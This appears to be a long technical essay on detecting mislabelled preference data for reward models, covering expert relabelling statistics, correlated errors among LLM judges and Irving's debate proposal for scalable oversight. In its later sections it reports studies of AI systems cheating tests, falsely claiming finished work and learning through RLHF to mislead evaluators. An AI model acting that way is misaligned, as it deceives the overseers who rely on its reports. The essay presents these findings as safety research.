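The test works only if the rewrite changes nothing except the feature being tested. In one of *RewardExplainer*'s published examples, a user asks why cattle can fly, and the feature is answering directly before giving context. The original response is muddled, referring to cattle's "wings or the ability to fly" before denying that they can fly. The rewrite puts "No—cattle cannot fly" in front of it, and the score rises from 0.30 to 3.03. The edit changed the order of the answer but also added a clear, correct statement that the original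 lacked. Although AI judges gave the method's rewrites an average quality score above 9 out of 10, a developer should read a sample of the rewrites as well as checking their ratings.

### Blind relabelling

Rewritten pairs can show why the model and the labels disagree, but not how many of the original labels are wrong. To estimate that number, experts have to relabel a random sample from the whole region, including pairs where the model and the label agree.

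The experts should not see the recorded label, the model's prediction or the reason for choosing a pair. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), a study of how experts can improve labelling instructions, selected cases on which language models disagreed, but hid the models' predictions and the label that had led to each case's selection. For preference pairs, the developer should also shuffle the order of the two responses.

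Mixing in pairs from outside the region makes it harder for the experts to guess which labels are under suspicion, and it measures how often they contradict ordinary labels. That rate can be high, since experts also disagree with each other. In *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), a study of AI weather reports, three meteorologists judged whether the evidence supported, refuted or was neutral about the same 100 claims. Any two of them agreed on only 46 to 57. If experts contradict 40% of the labels outside a region, a rate of 45% inside it is little reason to conclude that the labels there are wrong.

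*Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) used a mixed sample to check AI labels for grammar corrections. Four people relabelled 50 pairs on which three AI judges had agreed and 50 on which they had split. Where the people reached a consensus, it matched the AI label on 77.4% of the unanimous pairs and 57.9% of the split ones. Those percentages fit 24 of 31 pairs and 11 of 19, so chance could explain the difference. Excluding pairs on which people disagree can quickly shrink a sample of 50.

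### Sixty wrong labels in a sample of 100

Suppose a flagged region contains 3,000 pairs, and experts judge 60 of 100 randomly sampled labels to be wrong. The 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong labels is

0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 100) = 0.60 ± 0.096

or about 50% to 70%. If the experts are right, the region contains roughly 1,800 wrong labels, and probably between 1,500 and 2,100. The labels are clearly too unreliable to train on as they stand, but the sample gives less guidance on what to do with them.

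| Treatment of the whole region | Wrong labels left | Correct labels lost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every label | About 1,800 | 0 |
| Flip every label | About 1,200 | 1,200, all turned into wrong ones |
| Drop every pair | 0 | 1,200 |
| Have experts relabel the other 2,900 pairs | Only the experts' mistakes | Only through the experts' mistakes |

If the true share is at the bottom of the interval, flipping the labels would achieve almost nothing. Dropping the region is safer, unless it contains the only examples of something the reward model needs to learn. If relabelling the whole region costs too much, the developer can drop it and pay for fewer new labels there.

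The 60% is an average, so it doesn't give the error rate in any part of the region. If half the region had 95% wrong labels and the other half 25%, the sample would look much the same, but flipping every label would leave 75% of the second half wrong. Dividing the sample by topic might reveal this, though an estimate from 50 pairs can be off by 14 points either way. The developer would need about 370 expert labels to narrow that margin to 5 points for the whole region.

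The result also needs a check for contested pairs, because experts who had no real preference and chose at random would contradict about 50 of 100 labels, only just outside the interval. Experts should therefore be able to say that neither response is clearly better, and at least two of them should judge each pair. If the labels are wrong by a standard the experts share, they will mostly contradict the same labels, so both will contradict close to 60%. If each contradicts 60% independently of the other, both will contradict only about 36%.

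### Checkable answers and better working conditions

Where a pair has a verifiable answer or an explicit instruction, a program can sometimes do part of the experts' work. *RE-PO* (2025) describes the pair it gave a label weight of 0.037. The prompt asked for a text to be classified with a single whole number between 1 and 14 and nothing else. The chosen response began with the right number, 13, but then added a long series of unrequested problems and solutions, some of them wrong. A program could easily detect that this response broke the instruction, but that alone doesn't make the label wrong, because the choice would still be defensible if the other response gave the wrong number.

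Checking can also reveal that neither response should be preferred. In another of *RewardExplainer*'s examples, the task is to solve 2v − 24 + 26 = 0. The reward model preferred a response that works through the steps and arrives at v = 24 over one that only states v = 4. The correct answer is v = −1. A developer who wants the reward model to learn correctness should remove this pair from the data, whichever response the labeller chose.

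For questions that a program can't check, the developer can give labellers better tools and guidance. The guidelines for *Skywork-Reward-V2* covered how its human annotators used web search and language models. Its AI annotators used the same guidelines, with up to eight already-labelled pairs as examples. In the final stage, some of them could also search the web.

A developer could also test whether the original labellers choose differently when given more help. Some of them would judge a random half of the sample under the old conditions and the other half with more time and access to sources. If the help moved their choices towards the model's predictions, haste or missing knowledge would be a likely cause of the original labels. If it made no difference, the disagreement might come from taste, a misunderstood policy or a fault in the model. The labellers should not see the model's prediction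 during this test, because Shi and colleagues found that people with AI assistance correct the AI's errors less often.

### AI annotators and AI referees

Many suspect labels come from AI systems, and replacing them with human ones isn't always an improvement. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) had language models estimate what share of a group would find an online comment toxic, a task on which the models can beat individual people. They used 120 comments, each rated by at least 50 members of the group, and took the average rating as the truth. For women's ratings, a single estimate from a language model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's ratings.

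Their explanation divides the average squared error of k annotators into three parts:

error = bias² + γV + (1 − γ)V/k

Here V is how much one annotator's errors vary and γ is the correlation between different annotators' errors. Adding annotators reduces only the last term. If 70% of a group would call a comment toxic, one member's yes-or-no rating has an average squared error of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, even though members' ratings are unbiased on average. Averaging three ratings reduces this to 0.07, and averaging five reduces it to 0.04. A language model would match those averages on this comment even if its estimate were off by 26 or 20 percentage points, respectively. The model can therefore beat a few people without being very accurate.

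Combining estimates from more people would give a more accurate result than the model's estimate. Repeating the same model's estimate helped little because each repeat has the same bias, but combining models from different companies gave modest gains. The models did worse on rarer and more narrowly defined groups, and people were better than most models at predicting how men's and non-binary people's ratings of a comment would differ. Turning on a model's reasoning mode sometimes made its estimates worse, apparently because it began to apply a definition of toxicity instead of predicting what people would say.

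Amin and colleagues warn against extending the result to more contested subjects without new tests, and they didn't study preference pairs. To use an AI annotator on preference pairs, a developer would also need to decide what it should estimate. A model that predicts people's choices well can help check whether a label reflects a common preference. However, if most people believe a confident but false response, the model will accurately predict that they will choose it, even though the choice is wrong.

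A stronger model can help decide whether a label or the reward model is wrong, but it needs testing on the kind of pair in dispute. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that three leading LLM judges of the time preferred flattering responses in about 75–85% of pairs, while people did so in about 50%. In a region defined by flattery, those judges would have marked many good labels as wrong. If the stronger model makes the same mistakes as the labellers or the reward model, those mistakes are harder to detect because its choices would not look unusual.

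*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) gives an example of how to test a referee. The researchers rated 540 AI outputs for faithfulness to their source data, without seeing the AI judge's scores, and used the ratings to refine the judge's instructions. They then compared several current models as judges on these outputs and on 108 others they had set aside. The second set matters because instructions adjusted to match one set of ratings will usually perform better on that set than on others. Claude Opus 5 agreed best with the researchers on both sets, but it cost too much to use on everything, so they chose Kimi K3 as their main judge.

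The referee's agreement with experts also needs to be compared with how well the experts agree with each other. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), an LLM judge and an expert both labelled how an AI's claim fared after a user disputed it. Their agreement had a κ of 0.52, compared with 0.54 between two experts. The judge was about as good as a second expert on this task, but neither would be strong evidence about a single disputed label.

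A developer can save experts' time by sending them only some of the pairs. *AURA* (2026) estimates the chance that a person would agree with an AI judge's preference on each unreviewed pair, and uses the estimates to correct the judge's labels within a limited budget for human review. But if such a system picks the most doubtful pairs for review, their error rate will not match that of the whole region.

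A strong model and a random expert sample work well together for estimating what share of a region's labels are wrong. Suppose a model relabels all 3,000 pairs in the earlier example and contradicts 50% of the recorded labels. On the 100 pairs that the experts also judged, the model contradicts 52 labels and the experts contradict 60. The model seems to undercount by 8 points, so the corrected estimate for the region is 58%. If the model and the experts agreed on 90 of the 100 pairs, the margin of error falls from about 10 points with the expert sample alone to about 6.

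*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) develops a more elaborate method that also relies on random human checks. Its intervals remain valid however often the developer looks at the results and whenever the checking stops. They stayed valid in simulations where every AI judge was biased in the same direction, where the judges' errors were highly correlated, and where all the judges failed together on about 8% of cases. The guarantee comes from the random checks, so a poor judge makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. The method doesn't protect against mistakes by the human checkers.

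## Errors that disagreement cannot show

Expert relabelling can show how many labels in a region are wrong, but a developer first needs a reason to check that region. Disagreement won't point to it when the reward model has learned the labellers' mistake, or when every available model makes the same mistake. Disagreement also can't reveal problems with properties on which the two responses never differ, or faults that become common only after the chatbot has trained against the reward model.

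### Biases that the reward model absorbs

When a model fits a region separately and a fraction η of the region's labels are wrong, it disagrees with min(η, 1 − η) of them, so an error that nearly all the labels share causes almost no disagreement. A much weaker bias can also escape notice. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's example of strained raters, a fifth of the labels come from raters who choose one response 65% of the time instead of 50%, which raises that response's recorded share from 50% to 53%.

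A Bradley–Terry model that fits this share exactly has to give the favoured response a higher score. Inverting the sigmoid turns a probability p into the score gap ln(p / (1 − p)), so the bias adds

ln(0.53 / 0.47) − ln(0.50 / 0.50) ≈ 0.12

to the gap. The same three-point shift has a larger effect where the preference was already strong. Going from 90% to 93% adds 0.39, because near the ends of the scale it takes a bigger score difference to move the probability.

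Checking a model's predictions against held-out labels doesn't reveal the bias. On pairs that would divide raters evenly without the bias, an unbiased model disagrees with half of the unbiased labels whatever it predicts. A model that has learned the bias predicts the favoured response and disagrees with 47% of the biased labels, so it looks slightly more accurate. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that ordinary evaluation has the same weakness, since it usually compares the reward model with held-out labels from the same raters.

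The framework models this bias but doesn't measure it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, with little about people who compare chatbot responses. Strain might carry over from moderation work to preference work, or distressing prompts in preference work might cause it, but neither has been shown to change labels. Their proposed pilot study would compare three versions of an open model, Tülu 3, to see whether their measures of emotional style are reliable, but it wouldn't test whether strained raters caused that style.

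The best remedy is to record who gave each label, when, how far into a shift, and what the person had been reading. If a developer can separate the strained raters' labels from the others, about 170 labels in each group give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 65% and 50%. Without those records, the developer would have to compare the mixed dataset with labels from an unaffected workforce, and would need about 4,350 labels in each group for the same chance of detecting the difference between 53% and 50%.

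Both figures assume that the labels are independent, which is doubtful for raters who share an employer and a schedule. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of only 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. A developer can reduce this problem by comparing the same people at different times. The developer should assign prompts at random, because otherwise a run of upsetting conversations late in the day could look like a change in the raters. The comparison will still miss a bias that is equally strong under all the recorded conditions.

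### Mistakes that models have in common

Disagreement with an outside model can reveal a bias that the reward model has learned only if the outside model doesn't share it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies.

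Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured shared errors on preference pairs. They convert a panel of n LLM judges into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective size = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Five small open models, each prompted in two ways, made up a panel of ten. With ρ at 0.21, its effective size was 3.5. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91–93% on pairs from RewardBench 2, but ρ was 0.56 and the three counted for only 1.4 independent judges. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

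From these figures, we can estimate how well one judge can check another's labels. Suppose a judge with 92% accuracy labels 1,000 pairs, so 80 labels are wrong. The table shows how many labels each checker would contradict on average. The first two rows use the accuracies and correlations that Hossain and colleagues measured.

| Checker | Wrong labels contradicted (of 80) | Right labels contradicted (of 920) |
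|---|---|---|
| Another leading model (92% accurate, correlation 0.56) | 32 | 32 |
| A small open model (66% accurate, correlation 0.07) | 44 | 304 |
| A checker with independent errors (92% accurate) | 74 | 74 |

Another leading model would miss 48 of the 80 errors. The small model would catch more of them, but reviewers would have to find them among about 300 false alarms. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones raised the panel's effective size from 1.9 to 3.8. But the GPT, Claude and Grok panel was more accurate by majority vote, at 93.3% against 91.5% for the mixed panel. A large effective size isn't enough to make a panel accurate, since models that voted independently and at random would have the largest possible.

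The correlation of 0.56 may be too high, because the benchmark's labels can be wrong. If 4% of them were, judges that erred independently on 5% of pairs would still show a correlation of about 0.40, because they would usually contradict the same bad labels. Hossain and colleagues report that flipping up to 10% of the benchmark's labels barely changed the correlation among their ten open-model judges. This result is less reassuring for the leading models, which make so few errors that a handful of bad labels could account for many of them.

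Shared errors also make statistical tests for a region less reliable. For each sample of 100 pairs from one part of the benchmark, ten judges cast 1,000 votes on whether the preferred responses were better. The difference was significant in 79% of samples when the test treated every vote as separate evidence, but in only 52% when it counted each pair once. A developer who uses a committee of judges to look for mislabelled regions should therefore count each pair once.

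Judges can all agree and still be wrong. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All nine gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and they were right on 91% of those. Nine independent judges of similar accuracy would have been right on 99.99%. Kohli counted an answer as right if it matched the majority view of 100 people, and a third of the items came from those on which people disagreed most, so some of the answers counted as wrong may be defensible readings.

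Kohli tried better ways of combining votes, but they recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors, even with access to the correct answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but nobody could know which dissenting model to believe without checking.

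Using different models makes errors somewhat less correlated. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports an error correlation of 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between models of the same family and 0.47 between families. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to choose models whose failures overlap less. They compressed pairs of responses together, as a computer compresses files, and measured how much space this saved. Models with less in common by this measure shared fewer wrong answers on other tasks, with a chance-corrected rate of shared failure of 0.086, against 0.167 for the most similar models. Choosing models whose answers differed in meaning made almost no difference (0.139 against 0.141). These are associations among 38 models, so they don't guarantee that a panel chosen this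 way will catch a particular bias.

A more dependable remedy is a reference standard whose mistakes have a different cause. Running a program shows whether it works, however confidently the response describes it, and checking a quotation against the source document shows whether it is accurate. People may also provide a useful second reference. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some correlation is inevitable among both models and people, because a surprising event leads nearly all forecasters to make similar errors.

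Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure each judge's accuracy and find the mistakes that several judges share. This works only for mistakes that the people who prepared the examples don't also make. If experts, labellers and models all believe the same falsehood, their agreement will look like evidence that it is true.

### Properties that never vary or that nobody lists

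A preference label records a comparison, so it carries no information about anything the two responses have in common. Suppose a reward model adds w points to any response that cites an invented source. If both responses cite one, the gap between their scores is

(r(A) + w) − (r(B) + w) = r(A) − r(B)

and the training loss is the same for every value of w. Training on such pairs gives the model no reason to make w negative. Every label can be right, and the model can agree with all of them, while it still rewards invented sources. The fault starts to matter when the chatbot writes some responses with invented sources and some without.

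Preference labels can't show whether people dislike a feature that both responses share, which is a particular risk when the responses come from similar models. Tieman and Markou compared the meaning of 38 models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts. The average similarity between two models ranged from 0.61 to 0.84, where 1 means that the embeddings point in the same direction. Answers to the same prompt will always have something in common, but two models from different developers built their responses around the same peanut pun. Labels comparing those two responses couldn't show whether people were tired of the pun, because choosing either one meant choosing the pun.

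Once a developer knows which preferences the pairs can't measure, they can add pairs in which only one response has the missing property. Responses written by people may supply properties that no model's responses have. Letting labellers mark both responses as bad also helps, since a forced choice hides a fault that both share.

Some errors do cause disagreement, but no feature on the developer's list describes them. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from AI research. An AI agent building a test for covert misbehaviour might name the file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not think to look for it.

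To find such errors, somebody has to read a random sample of pairs from outside the suspect regions. If 300 random pairs contain no error of a new kind, the 95% upper limit on its frequency is about 3/300, or 1%. In a dataset the size of HH-RLHF, up to about 1,600 pairs could still be affected. The reader also has to recognise the error, which is harder when nobody has described it before.

### Errors that appear once the chatbot trains

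A reward model can overrate a rare kind of response without doing much harm until training makes that kind of response common. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's responses to some prompts contain a subtle falsehood, and the reward model scores these responses half a point too high. If β, the weight of the penalty for drifting from the original chatbot, is 0.1, ideal training multiplies their odds by e^(0.5/0.1), or about 148. This raises the odds from 1:99 to about 3:2, so about 60% of responses now contain the falsehood. If the preference data came from the original chatbot, only about 2% of its pairs for these prompts would include such a response, and a search might easily miss them.

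The rise in wrongly approved answers that *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* reported in 2024 occurred across most evaluators. In the two question-answering experiments, 71% and 76% of evaluators made more mistakes with the trained model than with the original, and in the programming experiment 90% did. The programming result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). The evaluators weren't trying less hard with the trained model, since they used the full three minutes with both models on the question-answering tasks. People with more time might have caught more of the errors.

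Later models still produce answers that look more successful than they are. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own 2026 evaluations on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These figures don't show that anyone believed the models. Bowkis and colleagues say that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, but they expect catching them to get harder as AI systems take on work that people find difficult to check.

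The best available way to detect these errors is to keep labelling during training. A developer can sample new responses from the partly trained chatbot and include questions with verifiable answers. If labellers approve a larger share of the answers but the share that is correct does not rise, the chatbot has probably learned to do something that labellers like for the wrong reasons. For questions without verifiable answers, a developer needs better judges than the people whose approval trained the chatbot, because those people may now be easier to mislead.

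### Irving's rule for errors in unknown places

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) explains why a low average rate of human error offers little protection against a system that chooses what people judge. He writes about debate, a proposed way to supervise AI systems whose work is too complex to check in full. In a debate, two AI systems argue for and against a claim, and people answer some of the smaller questions the argument depends on.

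It may be reasonable to assume that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of natural questions, meaning the questions they normally receive. But AI systems trained to win debates can steer towards questions that people rarely see. Suppose ε is 1%, and people get every question right except those of one strange kind, which make up 1% of natural questions. If 60% of a trained system's questions are of that kind, people get 60% of its questions wrong, even though the assumption about natural questions still holds.

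Limiting how far the questions change would restore some protection. If no question becomes more than C times as common as it was naturally, the error rate can't exceed C × ε. If ε is 1%, this bound is 10% when C is 10, but 100% when C is 100, which gives no protection.

Irving's proposal is to let one debater exploit possible human errors openly:

1. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob argues that it is false.
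2. Bob chooses a rule for rejecting human answers. The rule may reject answers to at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from a specified distribution, such as natural questions.
3. Whenever the debate depends on an answer that the rule rejects, Bob can replace it with any answer he likes.

If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that holds up under any set of errors of this size. An argument that depends on one obscure human judgement will fail, because Bob can replace that judgement. Nobody needs to know where the real errors are, since Bob can replace whichever judgements would weaken Alice's argument most.

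The same idea suggests testing whether a reward model's preferences would stay the same if an opponent could alter the 1% of its training labels where changes would do the most damage. Some models would fail this test. In the Arena case, flipping about 1,000 votes, less than half a percent of the total, raised the safety score by 37 points.

Irving describes several gaps in the proposal. Researchers can observe which questions trained debaters ask, but they may not know the natural distribution of questions. For either distribution, it is still only assumed that people are wrong on at most ε of the questions. The theoretical result also requires debaters with unlimited ability, and it is less clear what happens with real ones.

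Bob's rule would also be too large to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, and asking Cliff whether to reject each answer. Cliff returns to the same saved state after every question, so his decisions stay consistent. Sampling natural questions shows whether he rejects too many answers. However, Cliff would have to work out a good strategy before the debate begins, and Irving isn't sure how to avoid this.

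In a comment on Irving's post, Wei Dai asks how experiments could verify ε when many important questions have no ground truth to compare with people's answers. Irving suggests two partial solutions. In some cases, larger teams with more expertise and time can produce more accurate answers, which gives some information about ε if the natural distribution is known. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the rule starts to prevent useful work, then lower it slightly, though he concedes that this option "isn't amazing".

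Wei Dai's objection is still largely unanswered. A more careful team can find mistakes caused by haste or lack of knowledge, but it will miss those it shares with ordinary judges. Choosing ε by how much caution a developer can tolerate gives no evidence about how often people are wrong.

Wei Dai also doubts that many true claims would survive the rule. He imagines a debate about whether a particular program will ever stop, in which the debaters can consult an oracle that answers such questions. Only a tiny fraction of all questions about programs are relevant to that one, so Bob could reject every useful answer. Alice would lose even when she was right, unless she could prove her claim without the oracle. Irving's reply doesn't address this example. If real debates resemble the example, the rule would be safe but would leave many questions unanswered.

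Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, argues that a single error rate is too simple, because people make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or manipulated. Manipulation worries him most, since it can push the mistakes in one direction. A developer could record tiredness and time pressure along with the labels, but labellers generally can't report that a response has manipulated them.

### Undetected errors in automated research

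Bowkis and colleagues at UK AISI, including Irving, extend the argument to AI agents that do alignment research. Developers hope these agents will help establish whether the next generation of AI systems is safe. Some of this work involves judgements that people get systematically wrong, such as how much a laboratory test reveals about behaviour in the real world. Agents trained on those judgements would learn the mistakes, even if they weren't trying to sabotage the research.

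Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' mistakes to be harder to find than human researchers' mistakes. Training for approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves those they miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make, or rely on arguments that people can't follow. Reviewers may have to read more research in less time. Agents with the same training are also likely to repeat one another's errors, so a large body of research may contain less independent evidence than it seems to.

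Tests that share an assumption can provide much weaker evidence than independent tests. Suppose a safe system passes every test, while an unsafe one has an even chance of passing each. Ten independent passes would favour safety by 1,024 to 1. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten tests depend on a mistaken assumption, in which case an unsafe system passes them all. The ten passes then favour safety by only about 10 to 1, and adding more tests of the same kind hardly improves the odds. Ten checks on a preference dataset would have the same weakness if they all relied on similar LLM judges.

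Bowkis and colleagues discuss two possible solutions. Developers could train agents on tasks that people can check and hope that what the agents learn carries over to harder ones, but nobody can yet verify that it does without being able to evaluate the harder tasks. Developers could also break hard judgements into easier ones, as debate does, but they would still have the problem of combining pieces of evidence that share assumptions. The group suggests testing solutions on tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't. It also proposes a test in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and a second team uses AI assistance to look for them.

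Their case rests mostly on argument, because undetected errors are hard to count. It is strongest where a mistake could lead developers to release a dangerous system before anyone noticed. Many errors in preference data are less serious, and developers can correct them after users complain or, as with UltraFeedback's scoring bug, after somebody reads the data.
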